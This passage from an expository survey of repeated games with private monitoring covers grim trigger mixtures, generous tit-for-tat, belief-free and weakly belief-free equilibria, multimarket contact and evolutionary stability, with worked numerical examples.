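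Under this kind of cooperation, each player expects a total of 2.5, half of what full cooperation would bring, and even more accurate signals would not raise it. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, found the same kind of loss in a model of two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes when good fruit sometimes spoils on the way. They summed up the problem as "cooperation requires defection". In their two-round game, randomising makes some cooperation possible, but the outcome stays well short of full cooperation even as the chance of spoilage approaches zero.

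They overcame this loss by letting both players see a random public event between the rounds. In Wolitzky's example, suppose that with probability *s* the event is one after which both players ignore the first round and choose G. Cooperating in the first round costs 1 and now gains 2 with probability π(1 − *s*), so a player is indifferent when π = 1/(2(1 − *s*)). If *s* = 4/9, then π = 0.9 and the expected total rises to about 4.6. Making punishment less likely thus makes cooperation more common. It gives players less reason to cooperate, so in equilibrium they are willing to do so only if their partner is more likely to cooperate too.

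The signals have to be accurate enough to pick out those few defectors. If one partner in ten defects and one signal in ten is wrong, a partner who produces a bad signal is equally likely to have defected or cooperated. A partner who cooperated will choose G next unless they also received a false signal, so the probability of G is about 45 per cent. Punishing with B is worthwhile only if that probability is below 25 per cent.

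### Grim trigger mixed with permanent defection

Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, applied this idea to the infinitely repeated game and obtained the first nearly efficient equilibrium for discounted games of this kind. Each player randomises only once, at the start, choosing privately between grim trigger and permanent defection with probabilities that make the other player indifferent between the two. The result applied to patient players with accurate signals and required a restriction on the payoffs. Bhaskar and Obara (2000) later removed that restriction in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*.

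The construction is manageable because at any moment the partner is either still following grim trigger or defecting forever. A player's beliefs therefore reduce to one number μ, the probability that the partner is still cooperating. Bhaskar and Obara derive how μ changes after each signal. With independent errors, a player who has cooperated moves from μ to

μ(1 − ε)² / [μ(1 − ε) + (1 − μ)ε] after a good signal, and

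με(1 − ε) / [με + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)] after a bad one.

The numerators include the probability that the partner also saw a good signal, because otherwise the partner will have stopped cooperating by the next round.

In the first round, a bad signal is informative because the partner may have chosen permanent defection at the start. A bad signal should still lead to punishment after a long run of good ones, even though the player is then almost sure that the partner began with grim trigger. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, explains why. The latest signal may be false, with the partner still cooperating. Alternatively, the partner may have seen a false bad signal one round earlier and begun to defect, in which case the latest signal is correct. Each explanation needs exactly one error, so the two are equally likely when errors are rare and symmetric. In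 every other explanation the partner is defecting, so the chance that cooperation is already over is more than half.

After switching to defection, a player has even less reason to return to cooperation, because the partner has probably noticed the defection. Punishment, which was irrational under plain grim trigger, is now a best response.

### Why patience gets in the way

For the mixture to work, players must be willing to cooperate after good signals and to stop after a bad one. Let π be the value of μ at which a player is indifferent between grim trigger and permanent defection. It is also the probability with which each player must choose grim trigger at the start. When *g* = *l* and errors are independent, the payoffs X, Y and Z give

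π = *g*[1 − δ(1 − ε)²] / [δ(1 − 2ε)].

More patient players have a lower π. They stand to lose more if they wrongly abandon a cooperative partner, so they will keep cooperating even when the partner has probably stopped. In the running example, with δ = 0.9, π is 0.13. A player who starts with that belief, cooperates and sees two good signals becomes 82 per cent confident that the partner is cooperating. A bad signal in round 3 then reduces this to 30 per cent, but punishment is worthwhile only below 13 per cent. The player would therefore ignore the signal, and the strategies would not form an equilibrium.

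Bhaskar and Obara show that the mixture is an equilibrium if errors are not too frequent and π lies between 1/2 and a ceiling that depends on the errors. The ceiling is the level that a player's confidence approaches over a long run of good signals. It is below 1 because there is always a chance that the partner has just received a false bad signal. In the running example the ceiling is 0.8875, and the condition holds for discount factors between about 0.36 and 0.52, so players with δ = 0.9 are much too patient.

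The solution is to make them act as if they were less patient. Sekiguchi used Ellison's method of dividing the repeated game into several interleaved games. With nine games, rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on form another, and what happens in one game never affects how the players act in another. The discount factor within each game is then 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, which is in the required range. Each player starts each game by choosing grim trigger with probability 0.79, and the average payoff is about 0.68.

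The number of games must be a whole number, which can lower the payoff. Seven games give a payoff of only 0.43, because the players are still patient enough to need a large share of defectors. Ten games reduce the discount factor to 0.35, which is just too low. The device is also an awkward fit for a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average. With nine games, a bad signal in round 1 has no effect until round 10, and the players have only a 39 per cent chance of reaching that round.

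If the players can see a public random event, Bhaskar and Obara offer a smoother method. After each round, the event may tell both players to forget the past and start again, with each privately choosing between the two strategies as at the beginning. The chance of a fresh start reduces the effective discount factor to any value the players want. For the running example with different error rates, the best results that this method can approach within Bhaskar and Obara's conditions are:

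| Error rate | Probability of starting with grim trigger | Chance of a fresh start after each round | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 70% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 89% | 60% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 73% | 41% | 0.52 |

With very accurate signals, the players come close to full cooperation. At an error rate of 10 per cent they get 0.80, compared with 0.91 for tolerant grim trigger when the same signals are public. The loss grows quickly with the error rate, because noisier signals can support punishment only if more of the players defect from the start.

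Aoyagi and colleagues note that when players are matched at random from a population, a mixed equilibrium can describe different people using different fixed strategies, so no individual has to randomise. On this reading, the 10 per cent row describes a population in which about one person in nine begins each new game as a permanent defector. These defectors earn as much as everyone else, and their presence gives the others a reason to take bad signals seriously.

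The approach also extends beyond two players. Obara (1999) showed that, for some range of discount factors, the same mixture can be almost efficient in large groups when monitoring is almost perfect. Sekiguchi applied it to a ring of traders in which each supplies one neighbour and receives goods of uncertain quality from the other. A trader who cheats suffers only after the resulting defections have spread round the ring, so with *n* traders the patience condition becomes δⁿ⁻¹ > *g*/(1 + *g*) instead of δ > *g*/(1 + *g*). For ten traders with the payoffs of the running example, δ must exceed 0.86 instead of 0.26.

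### Signals that are nearly public

Players don't need to randomise if their errors tend to coincide. A player who sees a bad signal then has reason to think that the partner has seen one too and is about to punish, even though both know that nobody defected. Bhaskar and Obara show that the players cannot both begin with grim trigger for certain in equilibrium if their errors are independent, but that they can if the errors are sufficiently correlated.

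At δ = 0.9 the correlation has to be strong. If each signal is wrong one time in ten, the conditions for responding to a bad signal hold only if about 90 per cent of errors affect both players at once. A player who sees a false alarm must be that confident that the partner has seen one too, because punishing a partner who is still cooperating lowers a player's payoff much more than failing to punish one who has stopped. The average payoff is then about 0.51, because under grim trigger a false alarm still ends cooperation permanently.

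A better approach is to begin with a strategy that works well under public monitoring and ask whether it still works when the players occasionally see different signals. In *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2005) found that this depends largely on the strategy's memory. A strategy has *bounded recall* if it depends only on the signals from a fixed number of recent rounds. Every strict perfect public equilibrium with bounded recall remains an equilibrium when monitoring is close enough to public. The players have then almost certainly seen the same recent signals, so each can be confident that they agree on what to do next, and the small remaining doubt does not change a strict best reply.

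The running example has such an equilibrium when both players can see both signals. They cooperate in the first round and whenever the previous round's signals matched, whether both good or both bad, and they defect when those signals differed. A defection by one player raises the probability that the signals differ from 0.18 to 0.82, and the resulting expected loss exceeds the gain from defecting. The average payoff is 0.84. If each player instead received a private copy of the two signals, and the copies almost always agreed, the strategy would remain an equilibrium. An occasional discrepancy could lead one player to cooperate while the other defects, but their next actions would depend only on the next pair of signals.

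Grim trigger lacks this protection because a signal from long ago can still determine what a player does. Suppose a player saw a bad signal long ago and has seen good ones ever since. In some games, this makes it increasingly likely that the partner never saw the bad signal and has been cooperating all along. Grim trigger still requires the player to defect, but the player may do better by returning to cooperation. Mailath and Morris report that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger fails under private monitoring, however close the monitoring is to public.

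They also extended this finding to other strategies in which early signals can have permanent effects. If such a strategy can be described with finitely many states, and private signals vary enough in how strongly they point to different histories, then some sequence of signals will convince a player that everyone else is following different instructions. This happens even if players almost always receive equivalent signals.

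Limiting memory therefore makes cooperation more robust, but how much it reduces achievable payoffs in general is unknown. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that in some prisoner's dilemmas, achievable payoffs collapse if players must use the same bounded-recall strategy and respond to public signals in the same way.

### The limits of tracking beliefs

When two players' errors have separate causes, monitoring is not almost public, and the known belief-based constructions work only in favourable cases. Wolitzky calls these constructions delicate and difficult to generalise. Bhaskar and Obara can summarise a player's beliefs in one number only because grim trigger has two phases and never returns from the second. If players instead returned to cooperation after five rounds of punishment, the partner could be cooperating or in any of five stages of punishment. A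 player would have to track the probability of each, and the best action could depend on all of them.

Unequal payoffs complicate the proof even when there are only two phases. To approach the best outcome for player 1, Bhaskar and Obara let player 1 defect for a time while player 2 almost always cooperates. A public random event ends this phase, and player 2's reward then depends on what each player saw in the last round. But player 1 was certain to defect in that round, so if player 2 saw a good signal, player 2 knows that at least one error occurred. Whether player 1 is now likely to cooperate depends on how often errors happen together. The proof therefore needs either strongly correlated errors, or *g* at least as large as *l* together with a weaker condition on the correlation. Piccione had proved a similar result for *l* at least as large as *g* by making players indifferent between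 their actions, so that their beliefs did not matter.

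## Belief-free equilibria: cooperation without guessing what the partner saw

A player who mixes grim trigger with permanent defection must keep estimating whether the partner is still cooperating. This estimate becomes unnecessary if each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, because both actions are then equally good whatever the partner has seen. Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built folk theorems on this idea. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, credits Piccione with using it first and Ely and Välimäki with a much simpler construction.

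### Generous tit-for-tat

When *g* and *l* are equal, as in the running example, the simplest strategy of this kind is *generous tit-for-tat*. A player cooperates with probability r_c after a good signal and with a lower probability r_d after a bad one, and ignores everything that happened earlier.

Suppose the partner plays this way. Cooperating costs a player *g* in the current round, whatever the partner does. It also raises the chance that the partner receives a good signal from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. After a good signal instead of a bad one, the partner is more likely to cooperate in the next round by r_c − r_d, and the partner's cooperation is worth 1 + *g*. The effect ends there, because the partner's action two rounds from now will depend only on the next signal. Cooperating and defecting are therefore equally good when

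*g* = δ(1 − 2ε)(r_c − r_d)(1 + *g*).

Rearranging gives the condition that Aoyagi and colleagues derive:

r_c − r_d = *g* / [δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + *g*)].

The difference r_c − r_d is the *retaliation intensity*, which measures how strongly a player responds to a bad signal. In the running example it must be about 0.37, so a partner who always cooperates after a good signal should cooperate with probability 0.63 after a bad one. Cooperating then lowers a player's current payoff by 0.357 and makes the partner's cooperation in the next round 29 percentage points more likely. That increase is worth 0.9 × 0.29 × 1.357, which offsets the loss up to rounding.

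This calculation does not depend on the past, so the player is indifferent after every history. Every strategy is therefore a best reply to generous tit-for-tat, including generous tit-for-tat itself. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching to another strategy.

This solves the problem that made grim trigger fail. If both players start by cooperating, a player who sees a bad signal in round 1 still knows that it is false, but can now retaliate 37 per cent of the time without lowering their own payoff, because the gain from not cooperating now exactly equals the loss from the partner's likely reaction. Matsushima's independence assumption rules out such retaliation because the signal contains no new information about the partner.

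The condition fixes only the difference between r_c and r_d. Both players do best if the two probabilities are as high as possible, so r_c should be 1. Because every strategy earns the same against such a partner, Olszewski calculates the payoff as if the player always cooperated. The player would then get 1 per round, except that the partner sees a false bad signal with probability ε and becomes less likely to cooperate in the next round. The average payoff is

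V = 1 − δε(r_c − r_d)(1 + *g*) = 1 − ε*g*/(1 − 2ε),

or about 0.96 in the running example. The mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection paid at most 0.80 at the same error rate.

The players also do as well as they did with the best trigger for public signals. Their payoff is given by the earlier trigger formula, V = 1 − *g* × *a*/(*b* − *a*), with *a* = ε and *b* = 1 − ε. Under generous tit-for-tat, a bad signal about one player lowers only that player's payoff, so false alarms do less damage than under joint punishment.

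The drawback of this arrangement is that players have no strict incentive to cooperate, because defecting would give them the same average payoff. A player who always defects against generous tit-for-tat would also average 0.96, while the partner would average −0.25.

### Noisier signals require stronger retaliation

The retaliation intensity has 1 − 2ε in its denominator, so it rises with the error rate. For the running example:

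| Error rate | Retaliation intensity | Chance of cooperating after a bad signal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.996 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 35% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

A player in this equilibrium retaliates to offset the partner's temptation to defect, not to find out what the partner did. When the partner's conduct affects the signal less, the player must therefore respond to the signal more strongly to offset the same temptation. A player who wanted to identify cheats would instead hesitate more when the evidence was poor, as a juror should. Contrary to this equilibrium, participants in one experiment that Aoyagi and colleagues describe responded more strongly to more accurate signals.

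Retaliation cannot be stronger than certain cooperation after a good signal and certain defection after a bad one. At that point generous tit-for-tat has become ordinary tit-for-tat, and with still noisier signals the condition has no solution. The requirement is

δ ≥ [*g*/(1 + *g*)] / (1 − 2ε),

which is the threshold for grim trigger under perfect monitoring divided by 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 10 per cent it comes to 0.33. At δ = 0.9, the players can meet it as long as no more than about 35.4 per cent of signals are wrong. More patience hardly helps with signals worse than that, because even as δ approaches 1 the limit is only 36.8 per cent.

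Generous tit-for-tat works for every discount factor δ above the threshold, so patient players do not need the interleaved games that the grim-trigger mixture required. But δ does not appear in the payoff formula, so patience beyond the threshold does not increase their payoff. At an error rate of 30 per cent, they get 0.73 even if δ is 0.999. To do better with inaccurate signals, they have to collect evidence over blocks of rounds. Matsushima (2004) used this approach in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* to obtain a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma without requiring any particular signal accuracy.

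### When the temptation depends on the partner's action

If *g* and *l* differ, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner is doing in the same round. The partner must then respond to signals differently after cooperating than after defecting. Wolitzky presents the solution as a two-state strategy. In the Good state a player cooperates and, after a bad signal, moves to the Bad state with probability *p*. In the Bad state the player defects and, after a good signal, returns to the Good state with probability *q*. Otherwise the player stays in the same state.

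Let V_G and V_B be a player's average payoff when the partner is in the Good state and in the Bad state. With perfect monitoring, a player facing a partner in the Good state can cooperate forever and get 1, or defect now, gain *g*, and risk moving the partner to the Bad state. Against a partner in the Bad state, the player can defect forever and get 0, or cooperate now at a cost of *l* in the hope of moving the partner back. The choices are equally good in both cases when

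*p* = *g*(1 − δ)/δ and *q* = *l*(1 − δ)/δ,

which gives V_G = 1 and V_B = 0. Both probabilities are at most 1 if δ is at least as large as *g*/(1 + *g*) and *l*/(1 + *l*).

Wolitzky then adds a little noise. The equations are linear in the signal probabilities and have a single solution under perfect monitoring, so they also have one nearby when signals are almost perfect. With the symmetric errors of this game, the exact values are

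V_G = 1 − ε*g*/(1 − 2ε) and V_B = ε*l*/(1 − 2ε).

In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, *g* = 1 and *l* = 1/2. At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a cooperating player should switch to defection with probability 0.17 after a bad signal, and a defecting player should return to cooperation with half that probability, 0.085, after a good signal. Players who both start in the Good state get an average payoff of 0.875, or 2.75 on the textbook scale, where full cooperation gives 3.

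The running example allows both kinds of strategy, and they give the same average payoff. In the two-state version, *p* and *q* are about 0.054, so a player forgives about 19 bad signals out of 20. After the other one, the player defects for about 20 rounds on average, twice the length of the whole game, even if the partner keeps cooperating. Under generous tit-for-tat, a player retaliates after more than a third of bad signals but usually cooperates again in the next round. Two pairs of players could therefore have the same average payoff while one had frequent brief lapses and the other had a small chance of a lasting breakdown in cooperation.

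### Belief-free equilibrium in general

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, turned these examples into a general theory of two-player games. Let *h*₁ be everything player 1 has done and seen so far, and *h*₂ the same for player 2. A pair of strategies is *belief-free* if, for every combination of *h*₁ and *h*₂, player 1's plan after *h*₁ is a best reply to player 2's plan after *h*₂, and vice versa.

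In a belief-free equilibrium, a player who saw the partner's complete records would still have no reason to change plans. An ordinary sequential equilibrium requires only that a player's plan be optimal on average, given the player's beliefs about the partner's history. Every belief-free equilibrium is therefore also a sequential equilibrium, and can be verified without working out those beliefs. The grim-trigger mixture is not belief-free, since a player who learned that the partner had already switched to defection would want to switch too. Permanent mutual defection is trivially belief-free, so a belief-free equilibrium always exists.

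Players need not be indifferent between all their actions in every round. Ely and colleagues call the set of actions that are optimal for each player in a given round the *regime*. Under generous tit-for-tat, the regime includes both actions for both players in every round. In more complicated equilibria the regime changes over time, and it must change if one player is to get more than the other gets from full cooperation.

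Olszewski shows how this works by letting player 1 defect in some rounds without consequences. In those rounds the regime allows player 1 only to defect, while player 2 is indifferent and can be expected to cooperate. Player 1 cannot respond to signals in these free rounds, so player 1 must punish bad signals from all rounds in the remaining ones, which limits how many rounds can be free. In the running example, with δ close to 1 and nearly perfect signals, each bad signal must reduce player 1's chance of cooperating in some later round by 5/19. If 14 rounds out of 19 were free, each of the other five would have to include the penalties for 3.8 signals, a total reduction of 3.8 × 5/19 = 1, which is the largest possible. Discounting and errors raise each penalty slightly, so the free share must be slightly smaller than 14/19. The players can then come close to the most unequal division that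 the folk theorem allows in this game.

#### Exchangeable strategies

Ely and colleagues prove that if two belief-free equilibria have the same sequence of regimes, player 1's strategy from one and player 2's strategy from the other also form a belief-free equilibrium. This is because each player's strategy makes the partner indifferent between all the actions the regime allows, so any strategy that keeps to those actions is a best reply. Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games can be recombined in the same way.

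In the running example, one player could cooperate with probability 1 after a good signal and 0.63 after a bad one, while the other cooperates with probabilities 0.50 and 0.13. The retaliation intensity is 0.37 for both, so their strategies form an equilibrium. If both begin as if they had just seen a good signal, the generous player averages only 0.28, while the stingy one averages 0.96. The generous player can't improve on 0.28 by being less generous, because this payoff depends entirely on the partner's strategy.

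For given regimes, the possible equilibrium payoffs therefore form a rectangle, meaning that any payoff player 1 can receive in some equilibrium is compatible with any payoff player 2 can receive. With two-state strategies in the running example, each player's payoff can range from 0.045 to 0.955. Each player sets the other's payoff within this range by choosing their own probability of starting in the Good state.

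#### Strong self-generation

Belief-free strategies restore the recursive method that private signals had ruled out, because the partner's history alone determines a player's expected future payoff. The partner knows that history and can therefore keep track of this payoff, even though the player cannot.

Suppose that player *j* chooses actions with probabilities αⱼ and privately promises player *i* an average future payoff *w*ᵢ(*a*ⱼ, ωⱼ) that depends on what *j* did and saw. These choices generate the payoff *v*ᵢ if, for every action *a*ᵢ,

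*v*ᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, αⱼ) + δ Σ αⱼ(*a*ⱼ) Pr(ωⱼ | *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) *w*ᵢ(*a*ⱼ, ωⱼ),

where the sum runs over *j*'s actions and signals, and the two sides are equal for every action that the regime allows player *i*. A set of payoffs is *strongly self-generating* if promises from within the set can generate every payoff in it. "Strongly" refers to the equality, which is more than the public version demanded. It is not enough that the player should want to take one particular action. All the allowed actions must bring the same payoff.

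Ely and colleagues prove that every payoff in a strongly self-generating set is a belief-free equilibrium payoff. They find the largest such set with Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's shrinking procedure. They let a public lottery choose each round's regime to simplify the analysis, and show that a fixed cycle of regimes can replace the lottery when δ is close to 1.

In the running example, the partner gives a player 0.955 by cooperating and promising 0.955 after a good signal and 0.906 after a bad one. The player then gets 0.955 from either cooperating (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.950) or defecting (0.1 × 1.357 + 0.9 × 0.911). After a bad signal, the partner can deliver the promised 0.906 by defecting with probability 0.37 in the next round, as in generous tit-for-tat. The partner can also hold a private lottery between the best payoff in the set, 0.955, and the worst, 0.045, with a 5.4 per cent chance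 of the worst, which produces the two-state strategy. Ely and colleagues show that such lotteries always suffice, so players can obtain any of these belief-free payoffs using strategies with only two states, one that gives the partner the best payoff in the range and one that gives the worst.

If one set of signals is a garbled version of another, meaning that it could be produced by adding noise, then any belief-free payoff that patient players can achieve with the garbled signals is also achievable with the originals. In the running example, raising the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent shrinks each player's payoff range from 0.045–0.955 to 0.27–0.73.

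The theory is harder to extend to more than two players. The possible payoffs then no longer form a product of separate ranges, because several partners jointly determine what each player gets. Olszewski reports that Yamamoto characterised the payoffs for almost perfect monitoring, but with a much more complicated construction.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is special

With patient players and nearly perfect signals, belief-free equilibria achieve every payoff pair in the prisoner's dilemma that the folk theorem promises. Ely and colleagues found that this success does not carry over to most other games, and their formulas for the limit explain why. For a given regime, the highest and lowest payoffs that player *i* can receive are

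*M*ᵢ = max min *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, αⱼ) and *m*ᵢ = min max *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, αⱼ).

In both formulas, the outer choice is player *j*'s, from the actions the regime allows *j*. The inner minimum in *M*ᵢ is over the actions the regime allows player *i*, but the inner maximum in *m*ᵢ is over all of player *i*'s actions. If *M*ᵢ is larger than *m*ᵢ for both players, each player can receive any payoff between these limits. Players can also combine regimes, in which case the averages of the limits apply.

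*M*ᵢ includes a minimum because the player must be indifferent among several allowed actions. If one of them is more profitable in the current round, the partner has to cancel the advantage with a later penalty. The player's total is then no higher than the payoff from the worst allowed action.

In the prisoner's dilemma this loss is zero. A partner who cooperates ensures that the player gets at least 1, the payoff the players wanted, because even the player's worst response, cooperating, gives 1. A partner who defects ensures that the player gets at most 0, because that is the most any response can give.

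Compare a game in which only one side is tempted. A buyer can trust a seller or refuse, and the seller can honour the deal or cheat. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are those of Ely and colleagues' "one-sided prisoner's dilemma", and the action names are added for illustration:

| | Seller honours | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer trusts** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer refuses** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

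If both players could see everything, a patient seller would honour every deal for fear that the buyer would refuse from then on, and both would get 2. In a belief-free equilibrium, the buyer must respond to bad signals by refusing, and so must be indifferent between trusting and refusing in the rounds where this can happen. But if the seller is sure to honour the deal, the buyer gets 2 from trusting and 0 from refusing. The seller would have to impose a later penalty of 2 on the buyer for trusting, which would cancel the benefit of the deal. Payoffs fall least if the seller instead makes the buyer indifferent by cheating two times out of three, so that the buyer gets 2/3 from either action. The players can also include rounds where the buyer simply trusts, but their combined payoff never exceeds 11/3, compared with 4 when the seller always rewards trust.

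In the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different meeting places, belief-free strategies achieve only averages of the single-round equilibria, though these include every efficient outcome. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if both choose the risky joint project, mutual cooperation is easy to sustain because it is an equilibrium of a single round. Belief-free strategies miss only some of the unequal payoffs in that game.

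Ely and colleagues also give an example in which the approach fails. When played once, the game has one equilibrium, which gives each player a payoff of 1/5. By alternating between two other outcomes, the players could average 1/2 each, but every belief-free equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player 1/5, however patient they are. Ely and colleagues concluded that general folk theorems for private monitoring would need strategies in which beliefs matter.

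### Weakly belief-free equilibria

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free punishment is wasteful when signals are poor. Each player's payoff depends only on the partner's behaviour, so punishing one player cannot make the other better off. Under public monitoring, players could avoid most of this waste by moving future payoffs from the suspected defector to the victim as compensation. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, looked for a way to do something similar with private signals.

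A *weakly belief-free* equilibrium relaxes the definition by one step. A player's plan must be optimal whatever the partner did and saw in the past, except for the partner's most recent signal. The player must form beliefs about that signal but does not need to work through a long history to do so, because the monitoring technology determines the signal's probabilities for any given actions in the last round.

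Kandori's example is a prisoner's dilemma with *g* = 1/2 and *l* = 1/6. The signals are very noisy and tend to disagree:

| Actions in the round | Both signals good | Good for player 1 only | Good for player 2 only | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
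| **Both defect** | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Each player follows the plainest possible rule: cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one, with no randomising. To see why this can be an equilibrium, Kandori calculates a player's average payoff from each combination of actions today, assuming that both follow the rule from tomorrow. This table of payoffs is the *reduced game*. At δ = 0.99 a player's payoffs in it are:

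| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0.6413 | 0.6291 |
| **Player defects** | 0.6425 | 0.6279 |

In the original game, defecting is always better in the short run. In the reduced game, a player does better to defect if the partner cooperates and to cooperate if the partner defects. Game theorists call this structure *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to swerve only if the other does not.

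Because the players' signals tend to disagree, a player who has seen a good signal knows that the partner is at least as likely to have seen a bad one and to be about to defect, so cooperating is better. After a bad signal, the player knows that the partner has probably seen a good one and will cooperate, so defecting is better. Each signal acts like a private recommendation that the player wants to follow, given what it implies about the partner's recommendation. This pattern is a *correlated equilibrium* of the reduced game, and Kandori proves that weakly belief-free equilibria with one round of memory are exactly those in which players always play such an equilibrium.

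The rule also provides the compensation that belief-free strategies lack. When one player defects on a cooperator, the defector most likely receives a good signal and the victim a bad one. In the next round their roles are reversed, and the victim gains at the original defector's expense.

This equilibrium gives the players a higher combined payoff than any belief-free equilibrium of the same game. Defecting raises the chance of a bad signal by a factor of at most 15/8, so a belief-free strategy that kept both players indifferent in every round would give each a payoff of at most 3/7. Letting one player defect freely some of the time could raise their combined payoff to at most 8/7, or about 1.14. Under Kandori's rule, the combined payoff is about 1.27 at δ = 0.99 if one player begins by cooperating and the other by defecting. The equilibrium also survives small changes in the payoffs or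 signal probabilities because players strictly prefer to follow the rule, whereas belief-free strategies need exact probabilities and other strategies can invade them.

The example depends on unusual conditions. The signals must tend to disagree, and δ must be at least 0.98954, meaning relationships last about 96 rounds on average. The combined payoff of 1.27 is also well short of the 2 that full cooperation would bring. Still, Kandori showed that making players completely indifferent can lower payoffs more than the noise requires.

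### Firms that meet in several markets

Firms often compete with the same rival in many markets at once. For example, a ride-hailing company may face one competitor in dozens of cities. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) examines whether firms that see only noisy private signals can cooperate better by linking their markets. If the markets are identical and firms see each other's actions perfectly, linking the markets does not raise profits per market.

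As a benchmark, the firms can use Ely and Välimäki's two-state strategy separately in each market. Each firm's average payoff per market is then 1 − ε*g*/(1 − 2ε), the highest that both firms can get from a belief-free equilibrium in a single market. To improve on this, Iwasaki and colleagues divide the markets into two groups, A and B. A firm starts by cooperating in every market, and when it punishes, it defects only in group B.

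The improvement comes from how a firm decides to punish. Each bad signal in group B adds a little to the chance of punishment, as before. Bad signals in group A have no effect unless every signal in the group is bad, and then the chance of punishment jumps. If the rival is cooperating and the group is large, the signals are almost never all bad, so false alarms in group A cause almost no loss.

Under this lenient rule, a rival that defects in one group A market triggers the jump only if all the other signals in the group happen to be bad. Each further defection makes the jump more likely, so the first is the most tempting. If the strategy deters a rival from cheating in one group A market, it also deters cheating in several. Iwasaki and colleagues therefore have far fewer possible deviations to rule out.

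With enough markets in both groups and sufficiently patient firms, the payoff can exceed the benchmark, because the loss from noise then comes almost entirely from group B. With only two markets, the linked strategy never does better than treating them separately. In a numerical example with six markets, divided equally between the groups, and *g* = *l* = 0.1, the gains were modest. At δ = 0.7, the linked strategy was an equilibrium when 64 to 83 per cent of signals were correct, and it raised profits by 0.9 to 4.8 per cent. At δ = 0.9, the firms generally earned more by using the simple two-state strategy in each market.

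## Objections to equilibria built on indifference

Under generous tit-for-tat, cheating does not pay, but neither does honesty. Suppose one player in the running example uses the strategy while the partner always defects. Nine signals in ten are then bad, so after the first round the generous player still cooperates with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.63, or about 0.67. The first round, in which the generous player cooperates for certain, raises the discounted average to 0.704. Each time, the defector gains 1 + *g* and the generous player loses *l*, so their average payoffs are

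0.704 × 1.357 ≈ 0.96 for the defector and 0.704 × (−0.357) ≈ −0.25 for the generous player.

If both players retaliated a little more, each would have a positive reason to cooperate. But each would then do best to cooperate in every round, even after a bad signal, so neither would want to carry out the retaliation that made cooperation worthwhile.

### Defectors in a population

People can follow a convention that nobody has calculated, as long as those who try something else do worse and give it up. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, applied this test to belief-free strategies. Imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play the repeated game, and in which more successful strategies spread. Let U(*s*, *t*) be the average payoff of strategy *s* against strategy *t*, and suppose everyone uses *s*\*, which is a best reply to itself. A few newcomers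 try another best reply, *s*′. Against the incumbents they earn as much as anyone else, so their success depends on what happens when someone meets a newcomer. The strategy *s*\* is *evolutionarily stable* if U(*s*\*, *s*′) > U(*s*′, *s*′) for every such *s*′, and *neutrally stable* if U(*s*\*, *s*′) is never smaller than U(*s*′, *s*′). (Heller ignores differences between strategies that could never show up in play.)

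Generous tit-for-tat fails both tests. Permanent defection is a best reply to it, and a generous player gets −0.25 against a defector, while another defector gets 0. If a share *x* of the population always defects, defectors get 0.25*x* more on average than generous players. This advantage is only 0.0025 when one person in a hundred defects, but it grows as defectors spread. Eventually everyone defects and gets 0, and a lone generous player would do worse than the rest.

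Heller first shows that no symmetric belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if players do more than repeat equilibria of the stage game regardless of what they have seen. The proof uses the regime, the set of actions that are optimal in a given round. Because this set is the same after every history, newcomers can choose any action in it without losing anything against the incumbents. If they play an equilibrium of the game restricted to those actions, they do at least as well against one another as the incumbents do against them.

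Neutral stability also fails in almost all games, provided that signals carry some information about actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomers only have to defect. In chicken, two newcomers would like to choose opposite actions, and they can use an earlier round to coordinate. Each player notes whether they themselves cooperated in that round but received a bad signal. This can be true of both players only if both signals were wrong, so it is usually true of at most one, and that player can be more likely to take the tough action later.

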